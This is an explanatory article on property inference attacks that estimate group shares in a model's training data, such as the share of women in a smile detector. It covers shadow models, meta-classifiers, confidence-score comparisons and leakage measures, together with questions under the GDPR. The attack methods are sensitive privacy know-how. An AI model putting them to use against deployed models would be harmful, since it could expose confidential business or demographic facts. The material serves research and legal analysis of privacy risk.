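# Property inference and data protection law: what trained models reveal about the groups in their training data

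## What is property inference, and what does data protection law protect?

Property inference is a family of methods for estimating a statistical fact about a machine-learning model's training data from the finished model alone. Suppose a company releases a program that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling, which it built from tens of thousands of unpublished photographs of faces. An outsider studies the program and works out that only a fifth of the faces were women's, without seeing any of the photographs. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) uses the share of women in a smile detector's training data as its opening example, and also reports trying the inference on a public collection of celebrity portraits.

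An auditor might want a figure like this for good reasons, since it can show that a developer used a lopsided dataset. Suri and Evans also mention cases with more at stake. A lender's scoring model could reveal the racial make-up of its past borrowers, and a fraud detector could reveal the volume of a firm's transactions. A spam filter trained on a company's email could reveal how much of that email is negative in tone. Someone who learned, shortly before the quarterly results, that 80% of the messages were negative instead of the usual half might guess that business was going badly.

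The smile detector was trained on photographs of real people, so it raises questions of data protection law, above all under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR protects individuals, but property inference yields a number about a group, and it is not obvious that the GDPR is relevant to it.

### What is inside the smile detector

The smile detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "smiling" and "not smiling". Its training set is the collection of photographs used to build it, each labelled with the right answer. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes a model as a function that takes an input and a set of parameters. Here the input is a photograph, converted into a list of numbers, and the parameters are other numbers that determine how the function turns the photograph into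 an answer. During training, the computer runs many examples through the function, measures how wrong each answer is, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developer then stops changing the parameters and uses the model on new faces.

The model's parameters depend on the particular faces used in training, so a different mix would have produced different parameters, even though nothing in the process records that 20% of the faces were women. Property inference tries to work out the mix from these parameters. The classifier's outputs can also reflect the mix. They usually include a confidence score with each label, such as "smiling, 0.93" for one face and "smiling, 0.58" for another.

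Security researchers call anyone who attempts property inference an attacker, even a well-meaning auditor, and they call the model under study the target model. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can inspect every parameter. An attacker with black-box access can only submit photographs and see the label the model returns, sometimes with a confidence score.

Both situations arise in ordinary commerce. De Cristofaro reported in 2020 that some cloud providers let clients download a model, but that query services were more popular. These returned a label and a score, typically for $1 to $10 per 1,000 images. He defines white-box access loosely, to include an attacker who knows only which algorithm the developer used. Suri and Evans reserve the term for full access to the trained model. Their definition is more useful, because knowing the type of a model does not give an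 attacker its parameters.

### A fact about the group, or a fact about Anna

Attackers can try to learn several other things from the same smile detector. Take a woman called Anna, whose photograph may or may not be in the training set.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, an attacker who already has Anna's photograph might want to know whether a company used it to train a smile detector. A positive result would reveal little more than that the company had her picture, but if a hospital had trained a model on diabetes patients, a positive result would reveal that the person has diabetes. Membership inference also has legitimate uses. De Cristofaro points out that a regulator could use it to support a suspicion that a developer trained on personal data without a legal basis.

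Researchers dispute how much membership inference proves. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that an attacker who finds a matching record can rarely be sure whose it is. Several people may share the same age, job and postcode, so unless the training set covers the entire population, the target can plausibly deny being in it. This objection works well for tables of such attributes but seems weaker for faces, since a particular photograph rarely fits two people.

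In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some things about Anna and wants to learn another, such as whether she wore a headscarf in the photograph that the company used. Domingo-Ferrer describes the most obvious strategy, guess and check. The attacker prepares one candidate record for each possible answer, here a picture of Anna with a headscarf and one without, and runs membership inference on both.

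Reconstruction goes furthest and tries to recover the training photograph itself. Domingo-Ferrer notes that searching blindly for an item that holds 64 bits of information or more is computationally infeasible, and a photograph holds far more than that. The successful attacks he cites, against face recognition models and language models, work because models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data.

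All of these results concern one person. Property inference is instead used to estimate the group composition of the training set, meaning the share of records that belongs to each group, such as the share of faces that are women's. If Anna's photograph were removed from a set of 50,000, that share would still be a fifth. An attacker who reconstructed every photograph could work out the share by counting the women, but knowing the share is not enough to reconstruct any of the faces.

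Domingo-Ferrer concludes that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it may embarrass the developer but can hardly disclose anything private about a specific person. He allows one exception, in federated learning, where many devices train a model together, each on its own data. If an attacker can isolate the contribution of one phone, and that phone holds its owner's health measurements, then a property of the phone's training data is a property of its owner. Similarly, learning that a fifth of the faces in the smile detector's training data were women's reveals little about any one person if the data came from 50,000 strangers, but it reveals something about Anna if the data was the photo library on her phone.

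An attacker can also combine facts about a group with facts about a person. If an attacker learned that everyone in a training set had a certain disease, and then confirmed that Anna was in the set, the two findings together would reveal her diagnosis. The distinction between group facts and personal facts holds for most large training sets, but it depends on how many people the data describes and what else the attacker knows.

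Suri and Evans distinguish the training set from the population the developer drew it from. They define the attack as learning about the population, so they prefer the name "distribution inference". In a large random sample, a group's share is nearly the same as in the population. If a developer draws 50,000 faces at random from a population with 20% women, the share of women in the sample will almost always lie between 19.5% and 20.5%. An outsider who infers that share learns about the developer's customers if the faces came from them, or about a picture agency's stock if the developer bought the faces there.

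The literature uses these terms inconsistently, which matters for legal purposes. Some papers call this group-level inference "attribute inference". De Cristofaro uses "property inference" for facts that hold for only some of the training records. In his example, an attacker finds out that Alice appears in some of the photographs that Bob supplied for a gender classifier, which is a finding about Alice rather than about a group. A lawyer who applied his definition to the smile detector would start from the wrong facts.

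### Accents and Google traffic

Property inference began as a way to steal trade secrets. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) imagines an attacker who sells a speech recogniser that performs worse than a competitor's. Both products use the same well-known algorithms, so the competitor's advantage must lie in its training data, and the attacker wants to know what was special about that data. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues write that they are "not interested in privacy leaks". The *International Journal of Security and Networks* published the work under the same title in 2015 (Ateniese, Mancini and colleagues).

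For the speech experiment, the team trained speech models on 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open collection. Some models were trained only on speakers of Indian English, and others only on speakers with different accents. Accent was never an input or a label. The team then trained a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are other models, to tell the two kinds apart by their parameters. The speech models have a separate set of parameters for each speech sound, and the meta-classifier classified one set at a time. It was right on 922 of 1,016 sets, and on 306 of 314 when the team kept only the five sounds on which the accents differed most.

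The second experiment used 70 classifiers that separate web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that translate website names into addresses. Half were trained on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine, and half on web traffic with no Google searches. The meta-classifier correctly labelled 5,098 of 5,291 support vectors, which are training examples that this type of classifier keeps because they mark the border between its categories. Part of the meta-classifier's success may come from receiving actual training records as input.

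Ateniese and colleagues showed that a model can encode a fact about its training data that nobody meant it to learn, but they showed this under easy conditions. They assumed full access to the model, and they did not test a commercial product because they could not get legal permission. They also compared extremes. The difference between training data with only Indian accents and data with none is far coarser than the difference between data that is one-fifth women and data that is half women. They acknowledged that classifiers trained on data as skewed as theirs would probably perform badly and that a vendor would be unlikely to sell them.

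### What the GDPR protects

The GDPR protects natural persons and does not cover data about companies as such, so it does not help the vendor in that story. It also does not apply to dead people, although member states may make their own rules for them.

Its central term is personal data, which Article 4, in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is called the data subject. Someone can be identifiable without a name, through a number, location data, or features of their body, finances or culture. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and processing covers practically anything one can do with data, from collecting it to erasing it. The company that gathered the faces is a controller, and Anna is a data subject if her photograph is among them. The outsider could become a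 controller too, but only by handling personal data, and it is unclear whether "a fifth were women" is personal data.

The GDPR protects some personal data more strictly than the rest. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. *What are the rules on special category data?*, by the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts ten exceptions. Sex and gender are not special categories. If a developer records that Anna is a woman and also records her ethnic origin, only her ethnic origin is special category data, although property inference works the same way on both.

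The preamble to the UK GDPR, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, treats photographs as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification. A smile detector is not designed to recognise anyone, so its training photographs do not fall into the more strictly protected class of data merely because they show faces.

Data protection law does not cover anonymous information. In recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union describes this as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and expressly excludes its use for statistics and research from regulation. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. At first sight, a percentage about 50,000 unnamed people looks like anonymous information.

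In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before final negotiations could start, so the 2016 wording still applied.

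Several other laws can be called "GDPR-style" because they follow the same design. They protect information about identifiable people, place duties on whoever decides how to use it, and do not cover anonymous information. The closest to the EU's GDPR is the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the EU text that Britain kept and amended after leaving the Union. Its definition of personal data begins with the same words as the EU's. The EU also has a parallel regulation for its own institutions and a directive for police and prosecutors. Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, is similar.

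### Three questions about one smile detector

Under any of these laws, the smile detector raises three questions that must be answered separately. The first is whether the group figure, "a fifth of the faces were women's", is personal data, and if so, whose. The second is whether a conclusion about one person, such as that Anna wears a headscarf, is personal data when it may be false or a guess from statistics, and Anna may never have been in the training set. The third is whether the model itself, a file of parameters in which nobody deliberately stored a face, is personal data because someone could extract a face from it. A model might reveal the group composition of its training data without containing any recoverable photograph, or the reverse.

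## How is a group's share of the training data inferred from a model?

In most property inference methods, the attacker builds similar models from data whose group composition is known, then checks which of them the target model resembles. Suri and Evans describe the task as a two-player game, in the style of cryptography. The rules specify what the attacker knows at the start and what counts as success.

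### A game with two candidate populations

The players are an attacker and a trainer, who builds a model. Both know a distribution D and two transformations, G₀ and G₁, that change the make-up of D. For the smile detector, D would be photographs of faces in general, each labelled "smiling" or "not smiling". Suppose G₀ turns D into a population with 50% women and G₁ turns it into one with 20% women. The two populations differ only in these proportions. The women's faces look the same in both, and so do the men's.

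The game then goes as follows:

1. The trainer secretly tosses a coin to choose between G₀ and G₁.
2. The trainer draws a training set at random from that population.
3. The trainer trains a model on the set.
4. The attacker receives the model, or permission to query it.
5. The attacker guesses which population the trainer chose.

Someone who guessed blindly would be right half the time. Suri and Evans therefore measure success by the attacker's advantage:

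advantage = | P(guess G₁, if the trainer chose G₁) − P(guess G₁, if the trainer chose G₀) |

Suppose an attacker answers "20% women" for 90 of every 100 models from the 20% population and for 15 of every 100 from the 50% population. The advantage is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An attacker who always answers "20%" has an advantage of zero. The vertical bars remove the sign because an attacker who is reliably wrong could reverse every guess. Most experiments instead report distinguishing accuracy, the share of correct guesses. Here the attacker is right for 90% of models from the 20% population and 85% from the 50% population, which averages to 87.5%.

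The correct guess in this game depends on the population the training records were drawn from, not on which records the trainer happened to draw. If the trainer draws 50 photographs from the population in which 20% show women, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that 13 or more of them (at least 26%) will show women, but the correct guess is still "20%". Suri and Evans adapted their game from an earlier one for membership inference. In that game, the coin decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, so the attacker has to learn something about the particular training set.

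Suri and Evans give the simulated attacker and the simulated trainer separate data in their experiments. If the two shared photographs, the attacker's method might succeed by recognising traces of those photographs, and researchers could not tell whether it had learned anything about the population.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) instead try to estimate the group's share of the records that the developer actually used to train a language model. In a training set of only a few dozen records, that share can differ noticeably from the group's share of the population, so an estimate of one can be a poor estimate of the other.

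The game also makes the attacker's task much easier. The attacker chooses the two candidate shares, so must already have a suspicion worth testing, and the true share is always one of the two. Suri and Evans acknowledge that real attackers may not start with two such clear candidates.

### Reading the parameters

An attacker with white-box access can train a meta-classifier on other models' parameters, as Ateniese and colleagues did with speech models. The attacker first collects photographs like those the developer probably used and assembles many training sets from them, half of them containing 50% women and the other half 20%. The attacker then trains a shadow model on each set, using the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and training settings as the target model. The meta-classifier learns to predict the share of women in each shadow model's training set from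 that model's parameters. The attacker then gives the trained meta-classifier the target model's parameters to get a guess of the share of women in the target's training set.

The method needs many shadow models because training involves chance. Two smile detectors trained on the same mix from different random starting values will end up with different parameters. The meta-classifier has to learn to distinguish differences caused by the mix from those caused by chance. Suri and Evans used 800 shadow models for each candidate population.

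*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) reduces computing time by replacing separate shadow models with one shared network that contains several alternative routes, and treating each route as a shadow model. In a test on census data, this cut the time from 12.8 hours to 0.9 with little change in accuracy. For one of the two properties tested, however, both versions did barely better than guessing, so the accuracy comparison is informative only for the other.

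Neural networks pose a further problem because different lists of parameters can represent the same function. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes a number on to the next layer. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, with no biases. Neuron A has incoming weights 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron B has incoming weights 0 and 4 and an outgoing weight of −1. The parameters are 2, −1, 3, 0, 4, −1 if we list A first, and 0, 4, −1, 2, −1, 3 if we list B first. The network computes the same function either way, because the next layer adds the two neurons' contributions and a sum does not depend on order.

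A meta-classifier that receives a plain list of numbers treats these as two different models. A layer with 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, and which neuron ends up in which position is random. A pattern that reveals the share of women might appear in the third neuron of one shadow model and the twentieth of the next, so the meta-classifier would have to learn the same pattern separately for every position.

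In 2018, Ganju and colleagues addressed this by representing networks in ways that do not depend on the order of the neurons. One way is to sort every model's neurons by a fixed rule before comparing the models. A more effective way is to treat each layer as a set, which has no order. The meta-classifier applies the same function to each neuron's weights, producing a short list of numbers per neuron, and then adds the lists together. If neuron A gives (0.3, 1.2) and neuron B gives (0.5, −0.2), the layer's summary is (0.8, 1.0) whichever neuron comes first. The function for a later layer also takes in the summaries of earlier layers. The meta-classifier learns these functions during training, so they can adapt to whatever distinguishes the two groups of shadow models.

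*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018), the master's thesis behind this work, compared sorting, a graph representation and sets, and found that sets revealed the most. The approach can also reveal properties other than a group's share of the data. Ganju and colleagues report that a smile classifier leaked information about the relative attractiveness of the people in its training set. A classifier that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's activity leaked whether the machines that supplied its training data had security patches against two well-known processor flaws, information that would be useful to a hacker.

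Their design works for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. The order of the kernels is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, but the position of each weight within a kernel matters. A kernel that detects a mouth corner would stop working if someone shuffled its weights. Suri and Evans therefore list each kernel's weights in a fixed order and treat the kernel as one neuron, which let them apply the method to smile detectors with five convolutional layers.

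### Working from the answers alone

An attacker who can only query the smile detector has to infer the group composition of its training data from its answers. The simplest method, which Suri and Evans call the Loss Test, needs no shadow models. The attacker queries the model with two labelled test sets, one with 50% women and one with 20%. Models tend to do best on data like their training data, so the attacker guesses that the training data had the same share of women as the test set on which the model is more accurate.

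This method can fail if one test set is easier than the other. Suppose men's smiles are easier to detect than women's. Then every model may score higher on the set with 20% women, even those trained on data from the population with 50% women, and the attacker will give the same answer for all of them.

The Threshold Test corrects for how easy the test set is by comparing the target model with shadow models on the same photographs. It uses a modest number of shadow models, 50 for each candidate in Suri and Evans's experiments. The attacker measures their accuracy on both test sets and keeps the set on which the two groups of models differ more. Suppose that on this set the shadow models from the 50% population are right about 93% of the time, and those from the 20% population about 91%. The attacker picks the cut-off that best separates the two groups, perhaps 92%. If the target model scores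 91.2%, the attacker guesses "20% women".

Zhang and colleagues (2021) used individual confidence scores, which keep detail that is mostly lost when thousands of answers are reduced to one accuracy figure. They submitted a fixed set of queries to every shadow model, joined each model's confidence scores into one list, and trained a meta-classifier on these lists. The procedure resembles the white-box one but uses the model's answers instead of its parameters. It also avoids the problem of neuron order, because reordering the neurons does not change the answers.

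Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, proposed a method that uses the confidence scores without a meta-classifier. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a shadow model N, a target model T and one photograph, it is

KL(N‖T) = Σ N(c) × ln( N(c) / T(c) )

where the sum runs over the possible labels c, and N(c) and T(c) are the confidence scores that the two models give to that label. The result is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The attacker averages it over many photographs, half from each candidate population.

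The attacker then takes pairs of shadow models, with one model A from the 50% population and one model B from the 20% population, and computes a vote for each pair:

vote = KL(A‖T) − KL(B‖T)

A positive vote means the target model is closer to B. The attacker adds up the votes over all pairs and guesses "20% women" if the total is positive.

Here is the smallest possible case, with one photograph and two shadow models. The scores are invented.

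| Model | "Smiling" | "Not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| A (50% women) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B (20% women) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| T (target model) | 0.65 | 0.35 |

KL(A‖T) = 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.65) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.35) ≈ 0.166 − 0.112 = 0.054

KL(B‖T) = 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.65) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.35) ≈ −0.048 + 0.053 = 0.005

The vote is 0.054 − 0.005 = 0.049, which is positive, so the attacker guesses that the training population had 20% women. All three models would label this face "smiling", so an attacker who compared only labels would learn nothing from it. One photograph is weak evidence, because chance differences between models could easily produce a vote of this size.

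With 50 shadow models for each candidate there are 2,500 pairs, of which Suri and colleagues use a random 80%. They credit the method's success partly to these pairs, whose number grows much faster than the number of models. The formula itself does not support that explanation, because adding up the differences over all pairs gives a positive total exactly when the target model is closer, on average, to the 20% shadow models than to the 50% ones. Comparing the two averages would give the same answer. Using pairs can change the result only through a further step in the implementation, in which the differences are rescaled and each pair votes.

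The KL method outperformed the white-box meta-classifier in most of their experiments, which is surprising because an attacker who has the parameters can also compute all the model's outputs. Suri and colleagues suggest that the parameters contain too much information. A meta-classifier has to learn which of many thousands of numbers matter, while the KL method uses only the model's outputs. The result probably reflects the weakness of current white-box methods more than any safety in releasing a model's parameters.

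Some services return only a label, without a score. The KL formula can't be computed from labels alone because it would involve dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Suri and colleagues replace the missing scores with 0.99 for the returned label and 0.01 for the other. They also tried submitting ten slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the labels. If the model labels nine copies "smiling", the attacker can treat the score as roughly 0.9. This recovers some of the lost information but takes ten times as many queries.

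### Estimating the share itself

A test that only chooses between 50% and 20% is of limited use to an attacker who has no idea what the share is. The attacker can instead train shadow models across the whole range of shares and have the meta-classifier estimate the share as a number, which is called regression. Suri and Evans did this for most of their datasets, using shares from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tested models at shares in between, such as 35%, to check that the meta-classifier had not just memorised the eleven values. Its estimates leaned towards 50%, as expected when training penalises the square of the error, because estimates near the middle avoid the largest penalties.

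Stock, Lange and colleagues, in *Property Inference as a Regression Problem*, do the same with black-box access. They train 200 shadow models at each of nine shares from 10% to 90%, submit the same queries to all 1,800, and train a small neural network to predict the share from the outputs. The queries need not resemble the target model's training data, as long as the model gives meaningful outputs for them. However, the attacker has an unusual advantage, because they build the shadow models' training sets by deleting records from the original training data until the share is right. They did this to test a defence against the strongest opponent, but an outsider would not have those records.

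The game needs a different score when the attacker has to estimate the share as a number. In *Distribution inference risks*, Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022) let the trainer pick any share between 0% and 100% with equal probability, then measure how far off the attacker's guess is. Someone who has not seen the model does best by always guessing 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points on average. The attacker's advantage is the improvement on that average error.

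An attacker can also take a middle approach and choose among several ranges. In *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, Berthold (2025) adapts the set-based meta-classifier to handle between two and 20 classes, and treats the number of classes as a trade-off between detail and accuracy.

Regression can also improve accuracy in choosing between two possible shares. To distinguish 50% from 20%, Suri and Evans checked whether the estimated share was above or below the midpoint, 35%. This usually worked better than a meta-classifier trained only on models from those two populations, presumably because models at other shares also help to show how parameters change with the mix.

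### Counting what a generator produces

For a model that generates data, the attacker may not need shadow models. An image generator learns to produce pictures like those in its training set. If it also reproduces the proportions of men and women, the attacker can estimate the share of women by generating m faces and labelling them with a classifier. The estimate is k/m, where k is the number labelled as women. Zhou and colleagues introduced this kind of inference for generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) applied it to diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise, and trained the classifier on a separate collection of labelled faces. No classifier is needed for a generator that produces tables of customer records, because the tables already have a column for sex.

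The method extends to other statistics. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate graphs, which are networks of points and links such as friendships or molecules. The attacker generates graphs and calculates, for example, the average number of links per point. *QuanText* (2026) distinguishes estimating a group's share from "property existence inference", which determines only whether the group appears in the training data at all.

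When an attacker counts 1,000 generated pictures and the true share of women is 20%, chance typically moves the estimate by a little over one percentage point. Generating more pictures reduces this error, but not errors in labelling. If the classifier mistakes 5% of women for men and 5% of men for women, it will label 19% of the pictures as women correctly and another 4% wrongly, for an estimate of 23%. An attacker who knows these error rates can correct for them. The most serious difficulty is that a generator may not reproduce the training mix, for instance because it produces common kinds of face too often. An attacker cannot detect this by counting alone, but one with shadow models could measure the distortion and allow for it.

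### Pronouns and ovaries

Huang and colleagues showed that both approaches work on language models, using conversations between patients and doctors. Developers often take a general language model and continue its training on specialised text, a step called fine-tuning. The attacker wants to know what share of the patients in the fine-tuning data were women. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also asked the model directly, but its answers were unreliable. A language model learns to continue text, which does not require it to keep statistics about its training data.

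The first method is the counting method with prompts. The attacker submits an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 continuations, and has another language model label each patient as female, male or unclear. The attacker then discards the unclear cases, calculates the share of women for each of three prompts, and averages the three shares.

Discarding unclear cases can distort the result. Suppose that half the patients are women, but 60% of women's messages reveal their sex, for example by mentioning a pregnancy, and only 40% of men's do. Women will then make up 60% of the clear cases. Huang and colleagues could not have detected this problem in their experiment, because they had also removed the unclear conversations from the training data.

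The counting method also depends on what the developer trained the model to write. In one version of the experiment, the model learned to write the whole conversation, including the patient's messages. In the other, it learned to write only the doctor's reply. Patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, which the second model had little training in writing. When it generates a patient's messages, it draws on its earlier, general training, so the count partly reflects that training.

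For such cases, Huang and colleagues developed a method based on word frequencies. The attacker fine-tunes shadow models on conversations in which the share of women ranges from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points, with five or six models for each share. Each model generates about 100,000 texts per prompt. For every word, the attacker calculates the proportion of texts that contain it, then uses a statistical procedure to select the few dozen words whose frequency most closely tracks the share of women. The attacker trains a meta-classifier to estimate the share from these frequencies and applies it to the target model.

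Some of the words the attack relies on are unsurprising. For models that had learned the whole conversation, they included "his", "he", "her" and "female". For models that had learned only the replies, they included "ovaries" and "spotting", which a doctor might well mention, but also "reluctant". That word may reflect a real difference in how doctors write to women, or it may be a coincidence, since searching a large vocabulary with only a few dozen shadow models will produce some chance matches.

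This method requires much more knowledge than counting does. The attacker needs conversations similar to those used for fine-tuning, the size of the dataset and details of the procedure, including which general model the developer started from. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) still describes sampling and shadow models as the existing attacks on fine-tuned language models.

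### Why models leak

A smile detector can reveal the share of women in its training data only if what it learned depends on that share. A perfect rule for recognising smiles would be the same whoever was in the data. Hartmann and colleagues identify three ways a model can come to depend on the mix of groups in its training data.

The first is that the expected label given the inputs, E[Y|X], differs between the two populations. In their example, an online shop trains a model to predict who will buy a surfboard, and one of the inputs is the month. Customers in the northern hemisphere buy more surfboards in June, July and August, while those in the southern hemisphere buy fewer. A competitor who sees the model predict high sales in July can infer that most of the customers live in the northern hemisphere. A better model reveals more, because E[Y|X] is what the model is supposed to learn.

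This should matter little for the smile detector. As long as a photograph shows whether the person is a woman, changing the share of women in the training data does not change the photograph's correct label. The leak must then come mainly from the other two causes, which are both imperfections in the model.

One such imperfection is a poor fit between the type of model and the data. Suppose the true relationship is Y = X + 1, but the developer uses a model that can only multiply, Y = βX. No value of β is right for every X, so training settles on a compromise that depends on the values of X in the data. If they are 1, 2 and 3, the best value of β is about 1.43. If they are 2, 4 and 6, it is about 1.21. Anyone who sees β can tell which of the two datasets the developer used, even though the true relationship is the same in both, and collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the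 difference. (Hartmann and colleagues' derivation of this example contains a slip that reverses the direction of the change, but their conclusion is still correct.) A smile detector that is too simple to handle men's and women's faces equally well would make a similar compromise, fitting the larger group better.

The last cause is that training data is finite. Even a model of the right type learns only approximately, and it learns less precisely about groups with few training examples. A smile detector trained on 500 women tends to make more erratic judgements about women than one trained on 5,000. In Hartmann and colleagues' mathematical example, the two populations produce the same parameters on average, but the parameters vary more for one than for the other. An unusually extreme value therefore suggests that the model was trained on the population with the wider variation. This leak shrinks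 towards zero as the training set grows.

Hartmann and colleagues confirmed that existing white-box and black-box methods can exploit all three causes. When the right answers differed between populations, models that fitted the data better leaked more. When only the mix of inputs differed, and the attacker was estimating a share, models that fitted worse leaked more. They used small networks and artificial data to isolate each cause, so their experiments do not show which dominates in a real image classifier.

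The last two causes may help explain an odd result. Suri and colleagues expected a model to leak little about a trait unrelated to its task, since using that trait would not help the model do the task. They tested this on a model that detects open mouths by trying to infer the share of people with wavy hair, a trait almost uncorrelated with having an open mouth. Their KL method did poorly, as expected, but the white-box meta-classifier usually told the two populations apart. Merely changing the mix of inputs can apparently leave traces in the parameters, even where it has little visible effect on the model's answers.

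### Deleting the column for sex

Developers cannot reliably prevent this inference by removing the group attribute before training. The smile detector was trained on photographs, so sex was never a separate input that could be removed. In a table of borrowers, the developer can delete the column, but Zhang and colleagues found that this did not stop the inference. Suri and Evans, like Stock and colleagues, explain that other attributes correlate with the missing one. Occupation, working hours and marital status all differ between men and women on average, so a change in the share of women also changes the mix of those attributes.

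Hartmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that deleting the column could even make the group's share easier to infer. Suppose a lender's data includes many teachers, of whom 95% of the women and 85% of the men repay their loans. With the column, a good model learns these two rates separately, and neither depends on the share of women. Without it, the model can learn only one rate for all teachers, which is 90% if half the teachers in the training data are women and 87% if a fifth are. An outsider who knows the repayment rates for men and women could then work out the share of women among the teachers from a single prediction.

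## How much do models reveal about group composition in experiments?

In experiments, attackers' accuracy at telling skewed training sets from balanced ones has ranged from chance to nearly perfect. It depends on the data, the method and how much the group's share differs between the two sets. Most of the detailed measurements on classifiers date from 2021 and 2022 and were made on small networks. Better methods have since overturned some of them.

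### Nine networks and an open mouth

*Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo, 2021) tests whether larger networks leak more, since they have more parameters in which traces of the training data could survive. The experiment used nine small networks, with one to three convolutional layers and one to three fully connected layers, trained to detect whether the person in a photograph has an open mouth. The attacker had white-box access and tried to infer whether at least 70% of the faces in the training set were men's.

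For each of the nine designs, the team trained 1,800 shadow models, each on 2,000 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits. The share of men was set at random, above 70% in half of the training sets and below 70% in the other half. Sex was never an input or a label, and every model had to reach at least 85% accuracy at detecting open mouths. For each design, the team then trained a meta-classifier on the parameters of 1,500 models, used another 100 to tune it, and kept the last 200 as target models. The team ran the whole experiment, with 16,200 networks, on a laptop.

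The meta-classifier correctly classified 56% to 80% of the target models, depending on the design (medians of 30 repetitions), where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was below 67% for most designs, and Parisot and colleagues judged the real threat to be low. They found no clear link between network size and inference accuracy, and the fully connected layers alone usually revealed as much as the whole network. The finding about layers may not hold elsewhere, because Suri and Evans got more information from the convolutional layers when they inferred the share of women in a smile detector's training data.

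The 56% accuracy is weak evidence of any leak, since with 200 target models chance can easily shift accuracy by three or four percentage points. The figures in the middle are hard to interpret because the test mixed very different cases. It treated training sets with 69% and 71% men as opposites, just as it did sets with 5% and 95%. An accuracy of 65% could mean that the attacker recognised the lopsided sets and failed on the close cases, or that it did poorly on all of them.

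I would not read much into the missing link with size either.

The meta-classifier received each network's parameters as a plain list, with no correction for the arbitrary order of the neurons. A larger network produces a longer list, which is harder to learn from with the same 1,500 examples. Larger networks may well hold more information about group composition without giving this method an advantage.

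### How many records is a model worth?

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of leakage. An attacker who can tell 50% women from 51% has learned far more from a model than one who can tell 50% from 90%, even if both are right equally often. Suri and Evans therefore proposed a measure called n_leaked. It converts an accuracy into a number of records, by asking how many the attacker would have to draw directly from the training population to do as well as with the model. For two candidate shares the formula is

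n_leaked = ln( 4ω(1 − ω) ) / ln( r )

Here ω is the distinguishing accuracy, and r measures how similar the two shares are. It equals the larger of two ratios: the smaller share of women divided by the larger share of women, and the smaller share of men divided by the larger share of men. The closer r is to 1, the harder the two populations are to tell apart.

Suri and Evans prove that nobody who sees n records can exceed an accuracy of ½ + ½√(1 − rⁿ). Setting this limit equal to ω and solving for n gives the formula for n_leaked.

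Suri and colleagues used their KL method, which compares confidence scores, to distinguish smile detectors trained on data with 50% women from those trained on data with 20% women, with 89.6% accuracy.

4 × 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.373

r = the larger of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 (women) and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 (men), so r = 0.625

n_leaked = ln(0.373) / ln(0.625) = (−0.987) / (−0.470) ≈ 2.1

An accuracy of 95% would correspond to about 84 records if the shares were 50% and 51%, but only about 3 if they were 50% and 90%.

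These numbers are minimums, and the number of records actually needed can be much larger. Suppose an attacker actually draws two people from the smile detector's training population. The best strategy is to guess "20% women" if both are men and "50% women" otherwise. This strategy is right 64% of the time when the share is 20% and 75% of the time when it is 50%, averaging 69.5%. To reach 89.6% by counting women, the attacker would need 16 records. Distinguishing 50% from 51% with 95% accuracy takes about 27,000 records, compared with the minimum of 84.

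The measure still ranks results correctly when the two shares stay the same, but it understates leakage, especially when the shares are close together. Suri and Evans concluded that most of their attacks did worse than the best possible test on two records. Their formula does not support this conclusion, because no test on two records can reach the limit it assumes.

### Faces, X-rays, a census and hospital records

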